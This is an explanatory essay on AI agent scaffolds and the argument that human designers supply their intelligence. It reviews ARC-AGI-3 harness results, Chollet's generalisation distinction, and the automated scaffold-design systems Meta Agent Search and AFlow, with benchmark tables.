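# AI-designed agent scaffolds and the objection that human designers supply the intelligence

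## The objection that a scaffold carries its designer's intelligence, and the reply

A scaffold is the program around a language model that prompts it, gives it tools and memory, and orders its steps. The model alone takes in text and produces text. With a scaffold, it can also run code, search files, keep notes during a long job and review its own work. Most products that companies sell as AI agents combine a model and a scaffold. Many 2026 papers call a scaffold a "harness". *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven coding agents and treats the two words as near-synonyms. When it distinguishes them, "scaffold" means the structural code and "harness" means the shipped product that contains it.

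Engineers have written most scaffolds by hand, so critics question how much a high score reflects the model's own ability. One reply is that models have begun to write scaffolds themselves. The strength of this reply depends on exactly what the critics claim and on how much people still decide in advance when a model writes the scaffold.

### A scaffold in miniature

Suppose someone writes a short program to make a model answer school maths questions more reliably than it does in one attempt. The program sends the question to the model five times, each time asking it to work step by step, and stores the answers. It then sends each answer back with an instruction to find and correct any mistakes, and returns the most common corrected answer. The program is the scaffold, and the model it calls is the base model, whose weights (the numbers set by training) stay the same. Together they make up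 the task agent, which is tested and scored as a whole.

The model does all of the mathematics here, but a person designed the procedure. That person chose five attempts, when one would use less compute and fifty might be better, and decided to put the criticism before the vote and settle the answer by majority. The person also worded the request for criticism and chose to have the model check itself, when the program could have run the sums through a calculator. The majority vote relies on knowledge of how models fail. Wrong answers tend to differ from one another while right ones match, so agreement is a sign of correctness. The vote also works only because a maths question has a short answer that a program can compare with another, so picking the best of five essays would require a different method.

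### How far a scaffold can move a score

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games from ARC Prize, a non-profit foundation that builds tests of general intelligence. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, gets no instructions, and must work out the rules and the goal by making moves (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). Humans can solve all of the games. The score depends on efficiency as well as success. For each level, the foundation divides a human player's number of actions by the machine's and squares the result, so a system that needs ten times as many actions as the human scores 1% for that level.

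*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize in September 2026, reports two scores for OpenAI's flagship model on the same non-public games. The model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, a minimal scaffold that lets it carry forward whatever notes it selects. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The Provider Adapter run also cost less, at $18,817 compared with $26,098.

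Each figure is Astra's best on that harness, and the two come from different settings for how much the model reasons. At equal settings the gap is wider still, except at the very top:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

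TNW, in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, pointed out that Astra with reasoning effort set to "none" in the adapter beats Astra at full effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. TNW also took back its own comparison of Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored in the Standard harness.

The headline's conclusion is premature, though. Nothing in ARC Prize's description of the adapter concerns the games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which is about Sol, describes a likelier mechanism. ARC Prize's official harness at that time deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters, so Sol had to work out each game afresh at every turn. When its reasoning was kept and old material was condensed, Sol's score on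 the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI benefits from the higher score, but its explanation is believable because it trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning. If the explanation also applies to Astra, the adapter's designers contributed memory and no insight into the puzzles, and 62.7% understates what the model can do.

An earlier ARC Prize experiment is closer to the critics' concern. Before the launch, the foundation hired researchers to build scaffolds around three public games, then ran the scaffolds on the full public set, which those researchers had not seen. In a variant of one game, TR87, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a scaffold and 97.1% with one from Duke. In another, BP35, it scored 0.0% either way. The foundation concludes that hand-made scaffolds do not carry over to unfamiliar games, but its example is mixed. Neither TR87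 nor BP35 is on its list of the three games that the researchers built for, so the Duke scaffold seems to have carried over to TR87 but not to BP35.

Changing the scaffold can also produce large gaps outside puzzle games. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites results from SWE-bench Pro, a test of software repair, where Claude Opus 4.5 scores 45.9% in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding product. Six leading models in the standard scaffold score within 4.9 points of one another, so changing the scaffold mattered about twice as much as changing the model. Zhang and colleagues limit their claim to long tasks and models of comparable strength.

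### The objection

From gaps like these critics draw a conclusion that one can call the smuggled-intelligence objection. In steps:

1. The score of a task agent depends on its scaffold as well as on its base model, often heavily.
2. People wrote the scaffold, and they put into it their own understanding of how to solve the tasks.
3. When a program succeeds by carrying out what its author worked out beforehand, the success is evidence of the author's intelligence and not of the program's.
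4. Therefore part of the intelligence that the score seems to reveal belongs to the people who built the scaffold.

The idea that a program's success can be credited to its author is much older than scaffolds. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) describes an engineer who solves an IQ-test task and writes the solution as code. The code passes, but Chollet writes that "the only intelligence at work here is the engineer's". His historical example is ANALOGY, a 1960s program that solved geometric analogy puzzles because its developer had already solved them in the abstract.

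Chollet distinguishes two kinds of generalisation to separate the system's contribution from its developer's. System-centric generalisation is the ability to handle situations the system has not encountered. A program of hand-written rules can pass that test easily, because every input is new to it. Developer-aware generalisation is the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developer has encountered, so the developer's preparation no longer helps. Chollet adds that developer-aware generalisation is system-centric generalisation with the developer counted as part of the system.

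Chollet later co-founded ARC Prize, and the foundation turned the distinction into a testing policy. *ARC-AGI-3* excludes scaffolds that contain strategies for its games from the official ranking, because the benchmark is meant to measure the model and not the human intelligence that went into a special-purpose system. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, told Push to Talk in *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that the foundation had no interest in verifying "human intelligence baked into the prompt". Chollet makes the same complaint about prior knowledge that developers "injected" or "hard-coded", though neither he nor Kamradt uses the word "smuggled".

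How strong is it? Chollet's clearest cases are programs that people wrote from end to end, and a scaffolded model is a mixture. The maths program above contains no mathematics. So the conclusion can only claim a part of the credit, and the size of that part is hard to state even in principle. Zhang and colleagues write B(M, H) for the score of model M in scaffold H and split the variation in scores, over a collection of models and scaffolds, into three terms:

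Var(B) = Var_M(E_H[B]) + Var_H(E_M[B]) + interaction

Here E stands for an average. The first term measures how much models differ when averaged over scaffolds, and the second measures how much scaffolds differ when averaged over models. The interaction is what remains because a scaffold can suit one model better than another. For instance, a round of self-criticism helps a model that is often confidently wrong more than it helps a cautious one. When the interaction is large, the number of points a scaffold adds depends on the model, so one cannot treat the 37-point difference between Astra's two scores as the contribution of human thought.

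Some engineers would give a scaffold's designers much less credit. Barbaste and colleagues write that "the model supplies the intelligence" and the harness turns it into work. They offer this as a starting definition, not a finding, but one of their cases supports it. The coding scaffold mini-SWE-agent is roughly 100 lines long, and its results are in the same range as those of systems a thousand times its size. (The figures are self-reported and come from different models and dates.) A hundred lines leave little room for anyone's understanding of software repair. So the claim that people put their understanding of the tasks into a scaffold has to be checked case by case. It looks right for a scaffold written around particular puzzles but weak for one that only preserves memory.

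Kamradt draws the line between model and scaffold at the API, the interface through which outside customers use a model. He counts anything a company puts behind the API and sells for general use as part of the model, and anything a tester adds in front of it as help. He grants that the foundation "had to draw the line somewhere". Human ideas can cross that line, and what was once counted as a designer's help is then counted as the model's ability. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, began as an outside wrapper around GPT-3, and OpenAI later built it into its o1 model.

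### The reply

Suppose that no person had written the maths program, and that a model had come up with the five attempts, the criticism and the vote. Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, built a system of this sort, Meta Agent Search, in which a model programs new agents one after another. A program of this kind, in which a model writes or edits task agents, is a meta agent. One of its early designs is close to the maths example: it drafts several answers, refines them and combines the best. Other systems go further, among them the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own code. Put as strongly as possible, the reply to the objection runs:

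1. The objection counts against a scaffold only so far as people designed it.
2. Models now design scaffolds, and some of these outscore scaffolds by human experts with the same base model inside.
3. Intelligence lies in the process of working out a solution and not in the program that results, so whoever or whatever designs the scaffold earns the credit for it.
4. In the history of AI, learned parts have replaced hand-designed ones as computing power grew, and nothing marks scaffolds out as an exception.
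5. Therefore the designers' share of the credit is already passing to the models, and will go on doing so.

Chollet himself made the claim about process and product. He used it to deny credit to a program whose programmer had done the thinking, and it equally supports giving credit to a model that does such thinking itself.

The historical claim rests mainly on two texts from 2019. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) finds the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers build their knowledge of the domain into a system, which helps for a while. Then progress levels off, and a breakthrough comes from general methods (search and learning) that can use far more computation. The program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had spent years encoding human understanding of the game. Sutton advises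 researchers to build in only methods for discovering things, so that the search is done "by our methods, not by us".

A hand-written scaffold is a clear example of what he warns against. His essay gives both sides some support, since a critic can also cite it to argue that such scaffolds are a temporary crutch.

In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) expects learning to replace hand design in machine learning itself, as it did in computer vision. Engineers first programmed whole vision systems by hand, then wrote detectors for edges and textures and let a learning algorithm combine them, and from about 2012 let a neural network learn everything. Clune proposes "AI-generating algorithms" that would learn the architecture, the learning rule and the training environments. As an existence proof, he cites Darwinian evolution, an algorithm with no intelligence of its own that produced the human mind, though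 it required an amount of computation he calls unfathomable. If that is right, a product's intelligence need not come from intelligence in whatever started the process.

Hu and colleagues, including Clune, apply the argument directly to scaffolds. As an induction it is respectable but not compelling, because Sutton picked his examples for their prominence and four fields are a small sample. The evolutionary comparison fits least well, because Clune had in mind an algorithm that starts from scratch, while a language model that designs scaffolds has already learned from an enormous amount of human writing.

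### The rejoinder, and seven things people supply

Critics can answer that the human work has only moved. Clune anticipates this objection and partly concedes it. He repeats a point from earlier work that when a system learns its own learning algorithm, researchers shift from designing algorithms to designing environments, and he allows that people may still have to supply some of the basic materials. He proposes automating the design of environments too, which he considers the hardest and least studied part of the programme.

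Chollet's definition strengthens the rejoinder, because the "developer" in developer-aware generalisation need not be human. If a meta agent tests its scaffolds on sample questions from a benchmark and keeps the ones that score well, the developer has already seen that kind of question, and success on the remaining questions is weak evidence of how the scaffolds would perform on tasks that nobody anticipated. Replacing the engineer with a model changes who deserves credit for the scaffold but does not solve this problem.

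Human work might have gone into any of the three components that Hu and colleagues identify in an automated design method. The search space is the set of scaffolds the method can express. A meta agent that may only reword prompts, for example, will never find a scaffold that uses voting. The search procedure is the set of rules by which the method proposes, selects and keeps candidates, including the instructions to the meta agent. The evaluator consists of the tasks and the scoring rule used to compare candidates.

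People set up all three, and they make further choices before and after the search. That gives seven human inputs to look for in any system of this kind. They differ in how much of a solution they can carry. Choosing maths as the subject tells a meta agent nothing about how to do maths, whereas a starting agent that already takes a vote tells it a good deal. For the maths example they would be:

1. Choice of tasks: someone decides that the system should improve at school maths, where a program can check the answers, and not at giving legal advice.
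2. Evaluator: someone picks the sample questions, supplies the correct answers, and decides what earns a point and whether cost matters.
3. Search space and supplied parts: someone fixes what the meta agent may change and hands it ready-made functions, such as one that calls the base model.
4. Seed agents: these are agents that people wrote and from which the search starts. Hu and colleagues' search began with human-written agents that vote and that refine their answers.
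5. Search procedure: someone writes the loop and the meta agent's instructions, chooses the number of rounds, and decides how to use the archive, the stored collection of agents found so far.
6. Base model with its training text: the model learned from human writing, which may well include papers on voting and self-criticism.
7. Final selection and reporting: someone picks the agent to present, the test to run it on and the rivals to compare it with.

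## Meta Agent Search: a model that programs new agents

Meta Agent Search has a simple design, and researchers use it as a baseline for later systems. In 2024, Hu and colleagues ran it on grid puzzles, school maths, reading comprehension and two sets of exam questions. In every domain it produced an agent that scored higher than the hand-designed ones. A re-examination a year later found smaller gains and no benefit from building on an archive of earlier discoveries, one of the method's central ideas.

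### One round of the search

The search starts from an archive of seed agents, all based on published techniques. Chain of thought has the model reason step by step, and self-consistency does this five times and combines the answers. Self-Refine has the model criticise and revise its answer up to five times. In LLM Debate, copies of the model argue for two rounds in different roles, and Quality-Diversity collects deliberately different answers and combines them. For everything except the puzzles, the archive also includes an agent that first identifies the principles behind a question and one that first picks an expert role to answer in.

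Each round then runs as follows:

1. The meta agent reads the whole archive, with the code and score of every agent in it, and describes an idea for a new agent in words.
2. It writes the idea as a single Python function called `forward`, which takes in a task and returns an answer.
3. It reviews its own proposal twice. In the first review it compares the design with the archive, replaces it if it is not new enough, and looks for bugs and improvements. In the second it checks the code again for common mistakes.
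4. The program runs the new agent on a set of validation questions. If the code crashes, the meta agent sees the error message and tries to repair it, up to five times.
5. The program adds the agent and its score to the archive, and the next round begins.

The loop has no rule for choosing which earlier agent to build on, since the meta agent receives all of them, good and bad. The meta agent also gets little information about why an agent did badly, because it receives an overall score but no record of the questions the agent failed. Hu and colleagues call this evaluation naive and suggest that future versions let the meta agent study the logs.

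### The framework and the prompt

Agents are Python programs, so the search space in principle includes any procedure that a computer can carry out. Having the meta agent write everything from scratch would be wasteful, so the researchers supply a framework of fewer than 100 lines.

The framework's main part is a class for calling the base model. The meta agent specifies the output fields (for example "thinking" and "answer"), a role such as "Physics Expert", and a temperature, which sets how random the output is. The framework assembles the prompt, sends it, and returns the reply in labelled pieces that can go straight into the next call. A panel of four experts who review one another's answers therefore takes only a few lines of code. The search found an agent with this design for science questions.

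The framework contains no knowledge of maths or science, but it makes some designs much easier to write than others. Roles are a built-in setting, and the code comments, which the meta agent reads, include a sample prompt that mentions chain of thought and asks for step-by-step reasoning.

The prompt also addresses the meta agent as "an expert machine learning researcher" who is "deeply familiar with prompting techniques and the agent works from the literature". It asks for "interestingly new" agents and encourages the meta agent to "draw inspiration from related agent papers or academic papers from other research areas". The meta agent gets no papers to read, so it has to rely on what it learned in training. A critic could fairly call this an instruction to recall the work of human designers, but human researchers also draw on earlier work when they start a project by reading the literature,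 and they still get credit for the results.

Hu and colleagues also included in the prompt a list of wrong implementations that the meta agent might write, and found that its code improved. This is ordinary human debugging, done on the search procedure, that people would once have done on the agent itself.

### The puzzle experiment

The puzzles come from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid into the second and apply it to a new grid. Hu and colleagues used only puzzles from the easy public set with grids of at most 5 by 5 cells. They used 20 for validation and 60 for the test, and ran every agent five times on each set. The search lasted 25 rounds and cost about $500. GPT-4o (which the paper calls GPT-4) wrote the agents, and the agents ran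 on the older and cheaper GPT-3.5 to save money.

Human researchers decided much about how to solve the puzzles before the search began. Following earlier human work on ARC, they had agents answer by writing a program that transforms the grid. They also supplied a tool that runs a candidate program on the example grids and reports which come out right, and another that applies the program to the test grid. An agent with these tools can discard many wrong answers before submitting one, and doing so is a large part of solving ARC puzzles well.

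The best agent that the search found works in five stages:

1. It asks GPT-3.5 for five candidate programs and keeps those that get at least one example right.
2. It asks for "human-like" feedback on each of them.
3. It asks three experts, on efficiency, readability and simplicity, for further comments.
4. It revises each program three times in the light of the feedback and tests every revision on the examples.
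5. It takes the three programs that solve the most examples and asks for a final program based on them.

If all five candidates survive the first stage, this takes 41 calls to the model for one puzzle.

Hu and colleagues trace the final agent's design through the archive. The draft, refine and combine pattern appeared in round 3, diverse feedback in round 5, experts on particular traits in round 11, and human-like feedback in round 12. None of these ideas immediately brought a high score, and the final agent combined them. The researchers compare this combination to crossover in evolution and treat the early ideas as stepping stones.

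It is less clear whether the elaborate feedback improves the score. A blog review of the paper, *Review Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, points out that ARC checks only whether the output grid is right, so an efficient or readable program gets no extra credit. The reviewer wanted an ablation, which would remove the experts one at a time and measure the score again, but the paper has none. The agent's printed code also gives reason for doubt. Before each revision, it splits all the feedback into single words, deletes the duplicates and joins the rest in arbitrary order. A comment in the code gives the purpose as avoiding redundancy, but the model revising the program gets a jumble of words instead of coherent criticism. Some of those words may still be useful hints, but it seems more likely that the score comes from the simpler parts of the design: several drafts, repeated revision, and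 ranking by the examples solved.

The score was 13.7%, compared with 8.0% for self-consistency, the best hand-designed agent. The difference is about three of the 60 puzzles, and the margins of error (3.9 and 3.2 points) overlap. The researchers also picked their top three agents by accuracy on the test puzzles, which slightly inflates those agents' scores.

The same three agents then ran on other base models without further search. With GPT-4o, the best of them scored 37.0%, while the best hand-designed agents scored 23.0%. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the scores were 48.3% and 39.3%. These gaps are wider than the original one and are better evidence that the search found something generally useful. The advantage did not hold for every agent, since the one that did best with GPT-3.5 scored 38.7% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, slightly below plain Self-Refine.

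### Maths, reading and science

The search ran for 30 rounds on each of the other four tests, at about $300 a run. DROP consists of reading questions that require counting or comparing details in a passage, and its F1 score gives partial credit for partly correct answers. MGSM has school maths problems in several languages, MMLU covers general knowledge across many subjects, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions. Hu and colleagues repeated all four searches with an empty archive to see how much the seed agents contributed.

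| Test | Best hand-designed agent | Search with seed agents | Search from an empty archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 65.8 | 79.4 | 73.9 |
| MGSM (maths) | 39.0 | 53.4 | 67.5 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 65.9 | 69.6 | 68.5 |
| GPQA (science) | 31.6 | 34.6 | 32.7 |

The gains are large on DROP (13.6 points) and MGSM (14.4 points), but only about the size of the margin of error on MMLU and GPQA. The researchers suggest that a scaffold can catch errors in reasoning and calculation but cannot supply facts the model lacks. For example, one sample question from MMLU asks for the name of a W-shaped constellation, and a model that has never learned the name Cassiopeia will not find it by debating with copies of itself.

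The agents from the maths search also did well on maths tests that the search had not used. The best scored 69.5% on GSM8K, where the best hand-designed agent scored 43.6%, and 31.2% on GSM-Hard, compared with 18.0%. These tests closely resemble MGSM, the one used in the search, because MGSM consists of translated GSM8K problems and GSM-Hard puts larger numbers into GSM8K problems. Results outside maths were mixed. The maths agents scored up to 71.9 on DROP and beat every hand-designed agent, but none of the three matched the best hand-designed agent on GPQA.

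The runs from an empty archive are the most direct test of the objection that human designers supply the intelligence. With no human-written agents to copy, the search still beat all the hand-designed agents in all four domains. On DROP, the seed agents account for 5.5 of the 13.6 points gained. On MGSM, the search did far better without them, and Hu and colleagues guess that the meta agent explored more widely when it had no patterns to follow. Luck could also explain the result, because their margins of error reflect the choice of test questions but not chance events in the search, where one good idea in an early round can shape everything after it. The meta agent could also still draw on human designs, because the sample prompt in the framework and the appeal to the literature remained.

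All of these results come from models released in 2023 and 2024. GPT-3.5 with chain of thought solved only 28% of the MGSM problems, so a scaffold had many errors to correct. A stronger model leaves less room for improvement. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested Meta Agent Search and other automatically designed systems with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that a simple vote among five answers usually does at least as well and costs much less.

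### Does the meta agent learn from its archive?

The account of stepping stones assumes that the meta agent gets better at designing because it can see what it has designed before. El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, tested this assumption. They kept the set-up close to the original, with GPT-4o designing for GPT-3.5, seven seed agents, 30 rounds and the same four question sets, and varied which agents the meta agent sees before it writes the next one:

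- In the cumulative version it sees every agent so far, as in Meta Agent Search.
- In the parallel version it sees only the seven seed agents, so the 30 new designs have no influence on one another.
- In the evolutionary version it sees the seven agents with the best scores so far, whether people or the meta agent wrote them.

In each case the agent with the best score on the training questions (which serve the same purpose as the validation questions above) went on to a separate test. The scores are averages over three runs:

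| Test | Best seed agent | Cumulative | Parallel | Evolutionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 64.8 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 73.2 |
| MGSM | 38.4 | 41.2 | 51.8 | 53.5 |
| MMLU | 62.8 | 66.2 | 67.8 | 65.8 |
| GPQA | 30.0 | 29.7 | 31.3 | 28.5 |
| Average | 49.0 | 52.2 | 55.9 | 55.2 |

The cumulative column comes closest to replicating the original experiment, but its gains over the best seed agent are smaller. On MGSM the gain is 2.8 points, compared with the 14.4 that Hu and colleagues reported. On DROP it is 7.1 points, compared with their 13.6.

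The parallel version scores higher than the cumulative one on all four tests. But MGSM alone accounts for about three quarters of the difference in the averages, and the gap on DROP is only 0.7 points, while the parallel runs varied by 7.8. Three runs are too few to settle differences of that size. The results are good evidence that seeing earlier discoveries didn't help, but weaker evidence that it did harm.

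El and colleagues recommend the evolutionary version, which beats the cumulative one on average. It scores only slightly higher than the parallel version on the training questions (60.3 to 60.0), and that advantage disappears on the test. So even a well-chosen selection of earlier discoveries was, at best, about as useful as the seven human-written agents alone.

This result still supports the reply's claim that models can design scaffolds that outscore those of human experts, because the parallel version beats the best seed agent by almost 7 points on average. But it weakens the historical argument from Sutton and Clune, which depends on methods that get better as they search and learn. The parallel version does not learn from its own results. It amounts to asking GPT-4o for 30 designs and keeping the one that scores best. More computation produces more designs, but their typical quality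 still depends on what the model already knew and on the seven agents in its prompt.

It also means we can't assume that the ideas from rounds 3, 5, 11 and 12 improved the best puzzle agent just because they appear in its final design. El and colleagues did not run the ARC puzzles, so accumulation may have mattered more there.

It is uncertain why the archive failed to help. By the last rounds the cumulative prompt contains the code of more than 30 agents, many of them poor, and a 2024 model may have made little use of so much text. The demand for novelty may also push the meta agent towards odder designs once the obvious ones are in the archive. A better model or prompt might fix either problem, and the historical argument would then regain some of its force.

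Results with a recent model are mixed. Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Automating the Design of Embodied Agent Architectures*, adapted the search to agents that act in simulated environments, with Claude Opus 4.7 as the designer and published systems as seeds. For one navigation system, the search raised the success rate by 5.1 points on new episodes. For another, the changes raised performance by 4.0 points during the search but lowered it by 9.0 on new episodes. When the researchers tested these changes one at a time, a vote among three samples alone lowered performance by 7.0 points. For a question-answering system, the search found nothing better than the seed.

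### Diversity and cost

If a search produces 30 agents, they might be more useful together than the best one alone, provided different agents are good at different questions. To check this, El and colleagues listed each agent's scores on the training questions and measured the cosine similarity between every pair of lists. When each score is 0 or 1, the similarity is the number of questions both agents solve, divided by the square root of the product of the numbers each solves. If two agents solve 64 questions each and 48 of those are the same, their similarity is 48/64, or 0.75.

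The designed agents behave much alike by this measure, especially in the evolutionary version. Agents from the cumulative version look the most varied, but the measure makes weak agents look different simply because they share few successes. El and colleagues acknowledge this bias and report similar trends with another measure.

Together, the 90 agents from the three parallel runs still solved 95.3% of the MGSM training questions, counting a question as solved if at least one agent got it right. The best single agent averaged 56.2%. Much of that gap may come from having 90 attempts rather than from different skills, since one agent run 90 times would also get some hard questions right by chance.

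The cost analysis asks how many questions a designed agent must answer before it pays for its own design. Write C₀ for the cost of the search, c for the agent's cost per question and p for the share it answers correctly, with c′ and p′ for the best seed agent. After n questions the designed agent has cost (C₀ + nc)/(np) per correct answer, and the seed agent c′/p′. The two are equal when

n = C₀ / (p·c′/p′ − c)

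The denominator must be positive, so the designed agent can break even only if it costs less to run per correct answer than the seed agent. On DROP, the parallel version raised the score from 64.8 to 72.6, a factor of 1.12. To break even, an agent with that score can therefore cost at most 12% more per question than the seed agent. This condition is hard to meet for scaffolds that improve answers by calling the model more often, and on average the designed agents cost more to run than the seeds.

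El and colleagues found that the designed agent broke even only on DROP and MMLU, with the parallel version, after about 15,000 questions. They note that cost per correct answer is most relevant where answers can be checked cheaply and the task tried again. Where a wrong answer does damage, a higher score may be worth paying for however many questions there are.

The calculation also sets the design cost of the seed agents at zero. That is reasonable for a company that can take chain of thought or debate from a published paper, but it leaves out the years of research that produced those methods, which biases the comparison with automated design in favour of human design.

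### The seven human inputs

The choice of tasks revealed little about how to solve them. Hu and colleagues chose questions that an agent answers in one step and a program can mark, and they list longer interactive tasks as future work. The evaluator had the correct answers to the validation questions but supplied no methods for solving the tasks. It did, however, play a large part in selecting designs. In the parallel version by El and colleagues, only the evaluator separates a good design from 29 others. A person has to rebuild it for each new domain. In the instructions published with their code, Hu and colleagues ask users to change the scoring function, consider adding basic functions for the meta agent, and rewrite the description of the domain.

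The parts people supplied mattered most on ARC, where they included the decision to answer with programs and the tool for checking those programs. The framework helped less in the question-answering domains, though it made role-playing experts an easy choice. The seed agents helped on DROP but weren't needed to beat hand-designed agents on any of the four tests.

People wrote the search procedure's loop, its demand for novelty, its two reviews and its list of mistakes. They also chose to show the meta agent its whole archive, based on an idea about how discovery works, but El and colleagues got better results without it. The objection rests on the assumption that human design choices raise a system's score, and this choice seems to have lowered it.

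People were also involved in the final selection and reporting. Hu and colleagues wrote all the hand-designed agents used for comparison in their own framework, which keeps the comparison even but means nobody tuned those agents as their inventors might have. They used test scores to choose which ARC agents to present and renamed one whose original name was confusing.

The last of the seven inputs, and probably the largest, is the base model and its training text. When the archive is empty, or when the meta agent never sees its own discoveries, most of what goes into a design must come from GPT-4o's training. The designs are consistent with this. *Review Automated Design of Agentic Systems* calls them "human-shaped" because the meta agent arrived at peer review, committees and code review, which people invented for working in teams. The reviewer also suspects that readability and efficiency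 experts appeared in a puzzle solver because GPT-4's training had rewarded good coding practice. The model deserves credit for these designs if intelligence includes choosing and combining known ideas, but little if it requires ideas that the training text did not contain.

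## AFlow: searching over workflows built from supplied parts

Meta Agent Search lets a model write almost any Python program as an agent. AFlow, which Zhang, Xiang and colleagues introduced in *AFLOW* (2024), also represents scaffolds as code, but it gives the meta agent ready-made parts and uses a rule to choose which earlier design to change next. It outscored the hand-designed methods on all six benchmarks tested. But people wrote the parts, using ideas from published techniques, so human designers may deserve some of the credit.

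### Workflows and operators

In AFlow, a workflow is a set of model calls joined by code. Each call is a node with four settings: the model, the prompt, the temperature and the output format. The code passes results between nodes and can contain loops and conditions, such as "if the test fails, ask for a correction". AFlow fixes the model, temperature and format to keep the search manageable, so the meta agent can change only the prompts, the code and the choice of operators.

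An operator is a ready-made piece of workflow that does one common job. Zhang and colleagues wrote these:

- Generate produces an answer or a piece of code.
- Format puts an answer into the required form.
- Review and Revise criticises a solution and then rewrites it.
- Ensemble shows the model several solutions, labelled A, B, C and so on, and returns the one it picks.
- Programmer asks the model for a Python program that solves the problem and runs it, with up to three attempts if the code fails.
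- Test runs a piece of code on sample test cases and asks the model to repair it when a case fails.
- Custom is a plain model call for which the meta agent writes the prompt.

Programmer and Test are the most powerful of these because they check the model's work by running code rather than relying on the model's own evaluation.

### One round of the search

Monte Carlo tree search is a method for choosing which of many possibilities to explore further, best known from programs that play Go. These programs cannot examine every way a game might continue, so they build a tree of positions gradually. In each round, the search follows the tree to a promising position, adds a move it has not tried, and estimates the value of the new position. The classic version makes this estimate by playing random moves to the end of the game. The search then uses the result to update every position on the path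 that led there. The usual selection rule gives a bonus to positions with few visits, so a good move that lost its first game by bad luck can still be tried again.

In AFlow, each point in the tree is a complete workflow, and its branches are edited versions of it. The search starts from a blank template containing a single model call with no prompt. A fifth of the questions serve for validation and the rest for the final test. Each round has four steps:

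1. **Select.** The program picks one workflow to edit, from the best three so far and the blank template.
2. **Edit.** The meta agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reads the workflow, the record of earlier edits to it, and logs that show the workflow's answers beside the expected ones. It then makes one change, such as adding an operator or rewording a prompt.
3. **Run.** The new workflow answers the validation questions five times, and the average is its score.
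4. **Record.** The program files the edit under the parent workflow as a success or a failure. The meta agent sees this record if the same parent comes up again.

The search ends after 20 rounds, or earlier if the best three workflows stop changing. AFlow gives its meta agent a shorter history than Meta Agent Search does, and much more information about why a design failed.

The chance of selecting workflow i is

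P(i) = λ · 1/n + (1 − λ) · exp(α(sᵢ − s_max)) / Σⱼ exp(α(sⱼ − s_max))

Here n is the number of candidates, sᵢ is the score of candidate i and s_max is the best score. The first term gives every candidate an equal share, and the second favours high scores, more strongly the larger α is. Zhang and colleagues set λ to 0.2 and α to 0.4. Suppose the candidates are the blank template and three workflows from the first five rounds of their search on MATH, a set of competition problems:

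| Candidate | Score | exp(0.4 × gap to the best) | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank template | 48.7 | 0.077 | 8% |
| Round 2 | 52.4 | 0.340 | 20% |
| Round 3 | 52.8 | 0.399 | 23% |
| Round 5 | 55.1 | 1 | 49% |

For the template, the sum is 0.2 × 1/4 + 0.8 × 0.077/1.815, or about 0.08. The search picks the best workflow in about half of the rounds and keeps a small chance of picking the template so that it can start over.

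This example assumes the scores are percentages, which the paper does not specify. If they were fractions (such as 0.487), every candidate would have a chance between 24.7% and 25.2%, so the scores would hardly matter. The detailed algorithm in the paper's appendix swaps the values of λ and α, which would lower the best workflow's chance to 34%.

AFlow's rule is only loosely a form of Monte Carlo tree search. It doesn't count visits, and a new workflow's score never changes its parent's score. *Exploit More, Explore Smarter for Budget-Constrained Agentic Search* (2026) describes it as random sampling weighted by score, with "no tree structure or visit statistics", though the record of edits still forms a tree. A more standard rule may work better. *Agent-UCT* (2026) reports that, over a fixed set of 61,344 possible workflows, its own tree search beat AFlow's rule in all five paired runs at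 the two larger search budgets. At a smaller budget it won three and lost two.

The record of edits is also noisy. In the MATH search, Claude proposed three times, in nearly the same words, adding an Ensemble to the round 2 workflow. The results scored 52.8, 47.2 and 52.4, while the round 2 workflow had scored 52.4. The program recorded the first as a success and the other two as failures, though the first improved the score by the equivalent of less than half a question on a validation set of about 120.

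### Results on six benchmarks

GPT-4o-mini ran all the workflows in the main comparison. HotpotQA has questions that need facts from several passages, HumanEval and MBPP are sets of short programming tasks, and the MATH problems all come from the hardest of its five levels. The hand-designed column gives the best of five methods on each benchmark:

| Benchmark | Single model call | Best hand-designed | Meta Agent Search | AFlow |
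|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 68.1 | 69.2 | 64.5 | 73.5 |
| DROP | 68.3 | 78.8 | 76.6 | 80.6 |
| HumanEval | 87.0 | 91.6 | 82.4 | 94.7 |
| MBPP | 71.8 | 73.6 | 53.4 | 83.4 |
| GSM8K | 92.7 | 92.8 | 90.8 | 93.5 |
| MATH | 48.6 | 50.8 | 35.4 | 56.2 |

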